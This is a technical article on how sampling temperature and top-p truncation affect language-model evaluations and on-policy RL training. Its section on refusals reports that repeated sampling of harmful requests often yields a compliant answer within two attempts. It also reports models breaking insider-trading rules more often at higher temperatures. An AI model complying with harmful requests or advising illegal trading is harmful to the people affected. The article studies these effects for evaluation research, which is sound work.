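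By their estimate, this takes almost nine times as many generated tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with the revision method. Most of the gain came from lowering the temperature, so the distinction matters less there than the X and Y example might suggest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the related model Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.05 with ordinary sampling, 5.29 with low-temperature sampling and 8.59 with the revision method. Phi-3.5-mini, however, did slightly better on that test with low-temperature sampling than with the revision method.

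### Truncation removes some outputs entirely

Lowering the temperature makes some tokens rarer, but an evaluator will still find them with enough samples. As Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) note in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text is possible. Truncation removes some tokens, so any text that needs a removed token has zero probability and won't appear in any number of samples.

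NVIDIA's settings (T = 1.2 in training, T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 in evaluation) show how large the gap can be. Suppose the rarer of two options has a probability of 14% at T = 1. In training, it would come up in about 18% of draws. In evaluation, it would never come up if the software applies the temperature before top-p. The lower temperature would reduce its probability to 4.6%, leaving the other option with more than 95%, so top-p would remove the rarer one. The same would happen in any two-way choice where the rarer option has a probability below about 14.6% at T = 1.

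Whether top-p sampling keeps a token depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. A threshold of 0.95 removes a token with 4% probability if another token has the remaining 96%, but it can keep a token with 0.5% if many other tokens are equally likely. A behaviour disappears only if every way of producing it needs a removed token. If the model can express a false claim in ten ways and one of them needs no removed token, it can still make the claim that way.

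The effect of truncation compounds over a long answer. If truncation removes an average of 1% of the probability at each position, the truncated sampler could have produced exactly the same text for only about one in 23,000 of the 1,000-token answers sampled without truncation. The two samplers' answers may still be similar in content.

Truncation can also remove the token that ends an answer. Welleck and colleagues prove that if this token always ranks too low to be kept, a model that would always stop under plain sampling can run forever. They found excessively long outputs with small models trained on Wikipedia text, and they propose versions of top-k and top-p that never remove the end token. Those models are old, so the experiment is mainly useful today as a warning that a truncated sampler can create a failure that is practically absent from the model's own distribution.

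### Why cold samples loop

Low temperatures can also cause failures. Google recommends in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* that users leave the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning. The advice covers only Gemini 3, and Google gives no figures to support it, but experiments on open models suggest similar effects.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, generating 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated any run of 30 consecutive units of text at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76%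 of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. OpenThinker3-1.5B's rate was 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones.

A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues suspect errors in what the student learned. They illustrate one possible cause with a small maze in which one of five paths from a junction leads to the goal. At the junction, the training examples take the right path 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30%. But a model that cannot tell the five paths apart spreads the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%, which makes going back the most probable single move.

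The power law for odds then makes the model loop at low temperature. If its earlier moves do not affect its choice at the junction, the model goes back 30% of the time at T = 1, 48% at T = 0.5, 90% at T = 0.2 and always under greedy decoding. At T = 1 it returns to the start an average of 0.4 times before taking a path, compared with nine times at T = 0.2. When Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on a maze of this kind, it reached the goal in 5.5% of greedy attempts, whereas choosing a path at random would succeed in 20%.

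A much smaller error is enough to make greedy decoding fail if the error persists. In a variant of the maze, the right policy was to choose among the five paths at random and try again after a dead end. The trained network gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, but the same path tended to stay slightly more likely than the others from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding therefore tended to choose the same path again after a dead end, and its accuracy was 44%, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures tested.

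Pipis and colleagues also observed that in real reasoning models, the longer a repetition goes on, the more likely it is to continue, so escape becomes harder. Raising the temperature helps the model get out of a loop, but the model still has not learned the right path. In a version of the first maze with some exploration, the trained network at T = 1 needed answers 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. The mazes are far simpler than mathematical reasoning, and the researchers say they do not capture everything in real loops. For measurement before RL, the rates on real models matter more, because a greedy evaluation can be full of loops that rarely occur in rollouts sampled at T = 1.

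### No single temperature shows the true model

T = 1 is arguably the model's own setting, because pretraining fits the probabilities at T = 1 to real text. But which distribution counts as T = 1 depends on how the developer stores the logits. When OpenAI built the temperature into GPT-2, the old T = 0.7 became the new T = 1. Later training can also use a different temperature. DeepSeek-R1's last training stage sampled at T = 0.7, so the model was rewarded for its behaviour at that temperature.

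Greedy decoding can miss the model's best guess, meaning the answer it gives the highest probability, as it does with X and Y. It can also get stuck in loops that the same model avoids at T = 1. The weights define a family of distributions, and the sampling conditions select one.

A lower temperature does not necessarily give a lower rate of bad behaviour. For example, at T = 1 a model might have a 10% chance of making a false claim on each of 450 prompts and a 60% chance on each of 50 others. The table gives the expected number of false claims if the model answers each prompt once and has only two options each time, to make the false claim or not.

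| Temperature | On the 450 prompts | On the 50 prompts | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 15.0% |
| 0.7 | 19 | 32 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 35 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Greedy | 0 | 50 | 10.0% |

The overall rate of false claims falls and then rises again. It is almost the same at T = 0.7 as under greedy decoding, but the false claims are distributed differently across the prompts. Under greedy decoding, the model is reliable on 450 prompts and always wrong on the other 50. In training at T = 1, more than half of the false claims would come from the 450 prompts that looked safe under greedy decoding.

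## How much do evaluation results change with the sampling settings?

Changing the temperature alone can move a small reasoning model's score on a short mathematics test by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the random seed can move it about as much. In safety tests, some models go from almost never breaking a rule to breaking it in half of their answers, while others barely change. So no standard correction can turn a published score into an estimate of how the same model will behave in training rollouts.

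### Scores on mathematics

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine open reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with about 7 billion. They used problems from two math competitions, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), as well as MATH500. Their default settings were T = 0.8, top-p 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, and they changed one condition at a time.

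| Condition | Values compared | Largest effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 seeds | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME |
| Evaluation software | two packages, two models | 4.5 points on AIME for one model, none for the other |

A seed starts the sampler's random number generator, so the first row shows how much results vary by chance when the settings stay the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues report this variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. But chance cannot produce a standard deviation much above 9 points on one pass through 30 questions, so the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst scores.

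Chance does not explain the largest temperature effects. On the two small tests, the researchers averaged scores over ten seeds at each temperature. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, noise alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between the best and worst of eleven temperatures, well below 15.

Accuracy tended to rise with both temperature and top-p. The temperature trend fits the finding that small distilled models often loop at low temperatures. The highest temperature tested was T = 1, so the results don't cover a training run at 1.2, such as NVIDIA's.

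Lower token limits reduced accuracy because they cut off some answers. Instruction-tuned models also scored lower when the evaluators left out the chat template, but some base models (models that have only been pretrained) may do better with no template.

### What remained of reported RL gains

Developers of open reasoning models had reported results under very different conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues list temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and from 1 to 64 answers per problem. They then reran the models on the same software and the same type of rented hardware, with ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests.

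The researchers tuned temperature and top-p separately for each model, so they compared the models with each at its own best settings. The table shows some of the results for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and for versions that other developers trained further with RL. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
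| Before RL | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the new runs showed no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks.

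RL improved base models more. Oat-Zero, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH500, up from 64.3%, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9%. All these results come from small models and RL methods from around early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much RL improves large models today. But they show that differences in evaluation settings, together with chance, can be as large as the gain a developer wants to measure.

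### The starting score

A reported gain can also be too large because the score before RL was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), examined seven widely shared papers on RL for language models, including one on training with spurious rewards and one on training with a single example. Most reported a score for the starting model well below the official figure from Qwen, its developer. A better prompt, a suitable temperature and more careful extraction of the final answer could have produced part of the apparent gain without any training.

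Two evaluations of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 differed by 30 points on the base model's score. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured 34.5% before RL and 74.4% after training with GRPO. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same base model and 77.9% for a version that another group had trained with RL. The apparent gain from RL is 40 points in the first evaluation and 13 in the second, and most of that difference comes from the base model's score.

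Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base model the same prompt as in RL training, without worked examples, and they acknowledge that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers to such prompts. Their 34.5% is therefore closer to what an RL run would start from, while 64.6% is closer to what a user could get from the base model without training it. The lower figure is the better predictor of how many of the first rollouts will earn a reward, but it is still approximate because the evaluation used T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and the RL rollouts used T = 1.

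How an answer begins can also affect accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO, using the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With 16 answers per problem, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the RL-trained model 19.3%. The RL-trained model usually began with "Alright". When the base model was forced to begin the same way, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the RL-trained model's. Repeated runs of the unmodified base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

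### One temperature for two models

RL usually lowers a model's entropy, so the trained model at T = 1 behaves somewhat like the original sampled at a lower temperature. Comparing the two models at the same temperature can therefore favor one of them.

Yue and colleagues found that the base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1, where its text became less coherent, while the RL-trained model stayed fairly stable. Comparing the two at a temperature of 1.2, for example, would therefore exaggerate how much RL had improved the model. They chose 0.6 for their main experiments because both models did well at that temperature.

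The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is average accuracy, and pass@256 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The RL-trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds.

The shared temperature affects both ends of this comparison. Suppose an easy problem requires 100 correct choices in a row, each between two options. At T = 1, the base model makes each choice correctly with probability 99% and the RL-trained model with probability 99.9%. A hard problem depends on a single choice between two approaches, and the right one has a probability of 5% before RL and 1% after. Without truncation, the success rates are as follows.

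| | Base, T = 0.6 | RL-trained, T = 0.6 | Base, T = 1 | RL-trained, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, one attempt | 95% | 99.9% | 37% | 90% |
| Hard problem, 256 attempts | 85% | 11% | almost 100% | 92% |

At T = 1, the RL-trained model leads by 54 points on the easy problem and trails by 8 on the hard one. At T = 0.6, its lead on the easy problem shrinks to 5 points and its deficit on the hard one grows to 73. The lower temperature favours the base model on both problems because it removes most of the base model's slips and makes the right approach to the hard problem very rare for the RL-trained model. It could favour the RL-trained model on other problems, such as those where the base model's most probable choice is wrong and the RL-trained model's is right.

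Truncation also changes the comparison. With top-p 0.95 at T = 0.6, the settings Yue and colleagues used, neither model in the example would ever sample the right approach to the hard problem. Coverage measured with these settings can therefore be lower than coverage from untruncated rollouts at T = 1.

Zhang and colleagues also saw the lead narrow with Qwen3-4B. The table gives their results at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, estimated from 512 answers per problem.

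| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% |
| 128 | 52.50% | 57.10% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% |

The researchers also ran the RL-trained model at two other temperatures. Its pass@256 was 58.25% at T = 0.4, 61.40% at T = 0.6 and 59.10% at T = 0.8. With 120 problems, the gaps from the T = 0.6 result amount to three or four problems, and the researchers give no confidence interval for them. Another pass@256 comparison in the same study has a gap of 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Temperature may therefore affect pass@256 here, but these results don't establish that it does.

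The base model ran only at T = 0.6 in this test. A different temperature might raise or lower its 61.64%, and either change would break the tie at 256 attempts. A somewhat lower or higher temperature did not restore the RL-trained model's coverage, but the experiment cannot show which model has greater coverage when each uses its best temperature.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. Most of the RL-trained models they examined were still level with or ahead of their starting models at ten attempts, so they saw no consistent loss of diversity. This does not contradict the other two studies, in which the base models needed far more than ten attempts to catch up.

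### Matching entropy

An evaluator can compare the base and RL-trained models at the same entropy rather than the same temperature. Yue and colleagues kept the base model at T = 0.6 and raised the RL-trained model's temperature until the entropy of its output was about the same. On AMC 2023, the RL-trained model's entropy was 0.22 at T = 0.6 and reached the base model's level of about 0.47 at T = 0.9. At the higher temperature, the RL-trained model solved slightly more problems when given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage.

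Matching removes the difference in overall randomness. If RL had only divided all of the base model's logits by the same number, the right temperature would reverse the change and the two models would behave identically. Some of the gap remained, which suggests that RL also changed which tokens the model gives higher probability.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this by sharpening the base model instead. They sampled from the power distribution, which applies a low temperature to whole answers rather than single tokens. This raised the base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. They then generated text with the base model but inserted the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These insertions made up only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on AIME reached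 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. A single temperature cannot reproduce such specific changes because it acts on every token.

Two models with equal entropy can differ in how much useful variety their answers have. Suppose one model chooses evenly between two approaches to a problem and always words each the same way, while another always takes the same approach but chooses evenly between two wordings. Both have one bit of entropy per answer, but only the first tries both approaches. Raising the temperature can also add entropy by making nonsense more likely, which doesn't improve coverage.

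### Refusals that flip

Refusals vary between samples too. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all receive the same label.

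| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but answers still flipped at T = 0, partly because of small numerical differences in the computation. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests at T = 0, while Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%.

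The judge is another cause, because it ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. This happened for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers, and for 1 of 643 with Llama. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other answers, it alone could produce about 51 flips, compared with the 81 that Larsen counted at T = 0. Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6% is better evidence that temperature changes the model's own decisions.

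Some flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests received at least two different labels across their 20 answers, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance was counted as refusal. Larsen reports that full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0%, and suggests that some answers at higher temperatures may have been too incoherent to help. Refusals can therefore become less consistent while harmful answers become rarer.

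The flip rate also depends on the number of answers sampled per request. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, the chance of getting both refusals and compliance is 23% with five answers and 56% with 16. A flip rate from five seeds therefore understates how many groups of 16 rollouts will contain both, and it doesn't measure the share of harmful answers that RL will encounter.

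The paper's estimate that a single sample misclassifies about 7.6% of requests covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge. A sample counts as wrong if its label differs from the most common label among the 20 answers from all four temperatures. When the paper instead used the most common of the five labels at each temperature, single samples were wrong 1.3% of the time at T = 0 and 9.7% at T = 1.

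For RL, the most common label among a model's answers to a request is the wrong thing to measure. If the model complies in 6 of 20 answers, the request counts as refused and a single compliant sample counts as an error, but a reward would act on the compliant answers as well as the refusals. Larsen recommends T = 0 for safety-critical deployments because it gives the most consistent behaviour, but consistency at T = 0 is weak evidence of how the model behaves in rollouts sampled at T = 1.

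Repeated sampling also finds compliance that one answer would miss. In 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. Getting a compliant answer for these pairs took a median of two attempts. Larsen presents this as an opportunity for attackers, but RL also samples the same prompt repeatedly, often 8 or 16 times in one step.

### Models that hardly change

The effect of temperature differs between models. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested six models on a scenario that called for financial advice in breach of insider trading laws. The Claude and GPT models' violation rates stayed near zero at every temperature tested. DeepSeek's rose from about 3% at T = 0 to about 50% at T = 0.5, and Qwen's rose from about 3% to about 25%. Mistral's started high and fell as the temperature rose.

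These patterns fit how temperature affects odds. Suppose a model chooses between a lawful and an unlawful reply, and the unlawful one has a probability of 49% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding always gives the lawful reply, so the model looks safe. But at T = 0.1, the unlawful reply already has a probability of 45%. The sharpest increases for DeepSeek and Qwen likewise came below T = 0.3. Mistral's fall would be expected if its most probable reply was the unlawful one.

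The results for Claude and GPT suggest that not every model becomes unsafe when sampled at a higher temperature. However, they come from only one scenario, and training samples far more answers than a test does, so behaviour too rare to appear in the test can still appear in training.

### How close the tests come to training

Few of these experiments used the sampling settings of an actual RL run. Yue and colleagues trained some of their own models with rollouts at T = 1 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, but evaluated at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and, in most tests, a limit of 16,384 tokens. The refusal experiment included untruncated sampling at T = 1, but it limited answers to 512 tokens, used no system prompt and tested finished models with no later RL run to compare against.

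Zhang and colleagues report figures from both their evaluation and their training log, which is rare. Their evaluation prompt asked for the final answer in a box, while the training prompt asked for it on a last line beginning with "Answer:". On AIME, 12.2% of the base model's answers under the evaluation settings contained no final answer. In the first training step, 40.8% of rollouts had no valid final answer, and only 7.1% were correct. The problems also differed, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the prompt and the sampler.

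The share of rollouts without a valid answer later fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the training problems rose to about 50%. Better formatting alone does not explain that improvement, because overall accuracy in the first step would have been only 12% even if the invalid rollouts had been as accurate as the others. Still, someone who had evaluated only with the boxed-answer prompt would not have expected two in five of the first rollouts to lack a valid answer.

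Commercial developers publish few figures of this kind, so most public evidence on the gap between evaluation and training comes from small open models solving mathematics problems. There is hardly any public evidence on harmful behaviour in the rollouts of large models.

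## When do sampled outputs stop being on-policy?

RL fine-tuning uses the policy to generate answers and then to compute how probable they were. The answers are on-policy when both steps use the same distribution. They become off-policy if the developer applies a temperature other than 1 or a top-p cutoff only when sampling, or if they come from an older copy of the weights. Developers can correct a temperature mismatch exactly, but no correction recovers the answers that a top-p cutoff removed.

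### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward J, which for a prompt x is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y)

The sum covers every possible answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer. Changing the weights changes only π, so the gradient of J is Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y | x). By the chain rule, ∇π equals π × ∇log π, which gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x)

This is an average over answers drawn from π, so the software can estimate it from a batch of rollouts without listing every possible answer. The estimator is called REINFORCE, and Zhao and colleagues obtain it by removing the KL penalty and reward normalisation from GRPO.

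The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update works token by token. The sum includes only tokens that the policy sampled, including the end-of-sequence token, so text that a tool returns adds no term to it.

Probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The average of ∇log π over answers sampled from the policy π is therefore also zero. So the expected update is zero when every answer earns the same reward, and subtracting a baseline from the rewards doesn't change the expected update. Both results require the answers to come from the same π that appears inside the logarithm.

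### Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another

Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.7, the sampler draws them with probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Now suppose the training software computes log π from the unscaled logits, as if the tokens had been sampled at T = 1.

When a token is sampled, the update raises its logit in proportion to the advantage × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability at T = 1, and lowers every other logit in proportion to the advantage × that token's own p. If every draw has an advantage of 1, these changes cancel on average when sampling at T = 1. When sampling at T = 0.7, they average to each token's probability at T = 0.7 minus its probability at T = 1, which is +0.09 for token A, −0.04 for B and −0.05 for C. Token A, already the most common, becomes more common even though all three tokens received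 the same reward.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this effect drift. When the average advantage is positive, drift pulls the model towards the sampler's distribution. But the sampler is the same model at a lower temperature, so its distribution moves too. If each round of training fitted the model completely to its samples, three rounds at T = 0.7 would take the example from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.88, 0.12, 0.005). Real updates are much smaller but go in the same direction.

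Zhao and colleagues' method never gives an answer a negative advantage, so drift explains why their training failed both below and above T = 1. Drift sharpens the distribution each round below T = 1 and flattens it above T = 1. Flattening makes the model's own samples less probable, which raises the training loss.

Their appendix proves that rollouts at any temperature other than 1 are off-policy, by showing that the sampler's distribution over whole answers differs from the model's. The proof assumes that the loss uses probabilities from unscaled logits. If the loss also divided the logits by the sampling temperature, the same rollouts would be on-policy for the temperature-scaled model. The result therefore applies when the sampler and the loss use different temperatures, and it doesn't rule out training at 0.7 or 1.2 when they match.

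A group baseline, as in GRPO, removes the drift from one-token answers because it makes the average advantage zero. In longer answers, the average advantage at a given point depends on how likely the partial answer is to succeed. It is positive where the answer usually succeeds and negative where it usually fails, so sampling at T = 0.7 sharpens the model's next choice in the first case and flattens it in the second. These effects occur in different contexts, so they don't cancel.

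### Two consistent choices

A developer who wants to sample at T = 0.7 can define the policy as the model at that temperature, with the logits divided by 0.7 in every probability the software computes. Training then optimises expected reward at T = 0.7, and the policy gradient is exact for that objective. But if the trained model picks the right one of two options 90% of the time at T = 0.7, it will pick it only 82% of the time at T = 1.

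OpenAI's 2019 code divided the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log probabilities. When Hugging Face's team left the division out, the KL divergence rose too fast. Off-policy drift could explain this, but the omission also changes the size of the KL penalty, and their informal test can't show which caused the rise.

The alternative is to keep the model at T = 1 as the policy and correct for the sampler. Each rollout's contribution is multiplied by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. With p for the policy and q for the sampler:

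average over q of (p / q) × A × ∇log p = average over p of A × ∇log p

The q in the denominator cancels the q in the average. In the example, the ratios are 0.87 for token A, 1.17 for B and 1.87 for C. Token C comes up about half as often as it would at T = 1, so each appearance counts almost double.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so it varies enormously between answers. If every token in a 100-token answer were drawn from the example's distribution, the weighted average would be about as noisy as a plain average over 1/337 as many answers, or about 24 rollouts for a batch of 8,192. A sampler at T = 1.2 is easier to correct because it draws rare tokens too often rather than too seldom. With that sampler, the weighted average over the same batch would be about as noisy as a plain average over 3,400 rollouts.

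Most developers apply the ratio to each token separately, which adds little noise. This corrects the choice of each token, but the text before that token still comes from the sampler. Many also use truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios and brings back some of the bias.

Neither choice guarantees a good temperature, as suggested by the weaker results that Liu, Lou and colleagues got with both models at 0.8. At T = 1, dividing the logits by the temperature doesn't change the probabilities, so forgetting to do it does no harm.

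### What clipping does to a mismatched ratio

The ratio that PPO and GRPO clip compares a token's current probability with its "old" one, from when the sampler drew it. For each token, the software maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where ρ is the ratio, A is the advantage, and clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. If the minimum picks the clipped term and ρ is outside the range, the token has no effect on the update.

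If the old probabilities come from the sampler at T = 0.7 and the current ones come from unscaled logits, the ratios start at the values in the table, although they should all be 1 before the first update. The last two columns give the weight of each token's contribution to the update.

| Token | Model at T = 1 | Sampler at T = 0.7 | Ratio before any update | Weight if the advantage is positive | Weight if it is negative |
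|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.87 | 0 | 1.87 |

Token C is already above the upper limit, so a good answer, which has a positive advantage, can't make it more probable. The upper limit doesn't apply when the advantage is negative, so a bad answer pushes C down with almost double weight. If C appears equally often in good and bad answers, with advantages of +1 and −1, the pushes should cancel, but C loses probability for reasons unrelated to the reward.

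The clipping range is also wrong for the other two tokens. Clipping usually limits the change in a token's probability to 20%, but here B can rise by less than 3% (from 0.300 to about 0.308) and A can rise by 38% (from 0.60 to 0.83).

Clipping can be a problem even without a temperature error. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that clipped tokens tend to have low probabilities and argues that PPO restricts their updates too much. An unscaled ratio makes this worse from the first step.

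### A ratio of 1 can hide the error

Many training programs don't take the old probabilities from the sampler. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), a study of RL in a low-precision number format, describes the usual sequence. The sampler records the log-probability of each token it draws, and the training software then computes the log-probabilities again in an "old log-prob" pass before updating the policy.

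If the pass that computes the old log-probabilities and the update both use unscaled logits, every ratio starts at exactly 1. Nothing is clipped and the logged ratios show no problem, but the answers were sampled at T = 0.7, so they are still off-policy. The ratio measures only how far the model has moved since the old pass, not whether the answers came from the distribution used in that pass.

To find the error, a developer has to compare the sampler's recorded log-probabilities with the trainer's. The open-source library verl logs several measures of the difference at every step, including an estimate of the KL divergence between the two. In the three-token example, the forgotten division gives a divergence of 0.023 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). For comparison, the Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 0.00022 for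 a model trained for long tasks with tools. Real text contains many tokens that are almost certain at any temperature, so the divergence could be smaller than in the example, but it should still be visible.

The comparison works only if the developer knows which log-probability the inference engine recorded for each token. Engines can calculate it before changing the logits (raw), after applying the temperature, or after applying every sampling step (processed). The table gives all three for the example at T = 0.7 with top-p 0.9.

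| Token | Raw | After temperature | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| B | −1.20 | −1.36 | −1.31 |
| C | −2.30 | −2.93 | −∞ |

If the engine returns raw values, the check misses the error in a trainer that uses unscaled logits and reports an error in a trainer that correctly divides by T. The replay procedure in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) therefore requires recorded probabilities that include all sampling transformations and the final rescaling.

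The meaning of "processed" log-probabilities can change between software versions. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on the vLLM forum, a developer of the training library prime-rl reported worse rewards after an upgrade. The new version computed these log-probabilities after top-k and top-p, whereas prime-rl's own patch had exported them right after the temperature step. Restoring the earlier definition did not change the reward curve, and the cause was a bug in how the trainer loaded saved weights. This doesn't show that the change in definition is harmless, because the two definitions give the same numbers when there is no truncation.

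### Why truncation is harder to correct

Importance ratios can't correct for tokens the sampler never draws, because they only reweight tokens that appear in the samples. Suppose the sampler uses T = 1 with top-p 0.9. It keeps tokens A and B, rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, and never draws C. If C is the only right answer, every rollout gets zero reward and the update is zero, although the true policy gradient would raise the probability of C. Importance ratios would only rescale the contributions of A and B, which are already zero.

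Reweighting recovers the policy's average only over tokens to which the sampler gives nonzero probability (q > 0). Recovering the full average therefore requires the sampler to give some probability to everything the policy could produce. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of RL with delayed rollouts, describes this requirement as absolute continuity.

Off-policy sampling is hard to detect from the ratios. If truncation keeps 90% of the probability, A and B each have a ratio of 0.9, well within PPO's clipping range. With top-p 0.99, every sampled token's ratio starts between 0.99 and 1.

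The full-vocabulary update also changes tokens that the sampler can't draw. When A or B appears in a bad answer, the update lowers that token's logit and raises all the others, including those of C and thousands of nonsense tokens below the cut. The tokens below the cut gain probability without being sampled, and no reward can correct this until one becomes probable enough to pass the cut.

### Sharing the mask

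The usual remedy is to make the trainer use the same truncated distribution as the sampler. At every position, the sampler saves the set of tokens it kept, known as the mask. The trainer sets all other logits to minus infinity before the softmax:

π(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_{j in the kept set} exp(z_j / T)

The policy is now the truncated model. In the example, the trainer also gives A and B probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, so their ratios start at 1, and C's logit gets no direct gradient. The mask stops the update from treating truncated samples as draws from the full distribution, but it doesn't recover C.

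*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) described an early version of a related idea. Its algorithm, NLPO, kept a second copy of the policy, updated it only periodically, and restricted the policy to tokens in that copy's top-p set. This was meant to keep irrelevant words out of the policy's choices, whereas newer methods save the sampler's actual sets so that the probabilities match.

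DeepSeek-AI calls its version Keep Sampling Mask. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says top-p and top-k help RL by keeping extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. But truncating only the sampler gives the old and current policies different sets of possible tokens. The report says this violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilises training. It also says top-p with a shared mask preserved language consistency during RL, but gives no figures and no comparison with a run without the mask.

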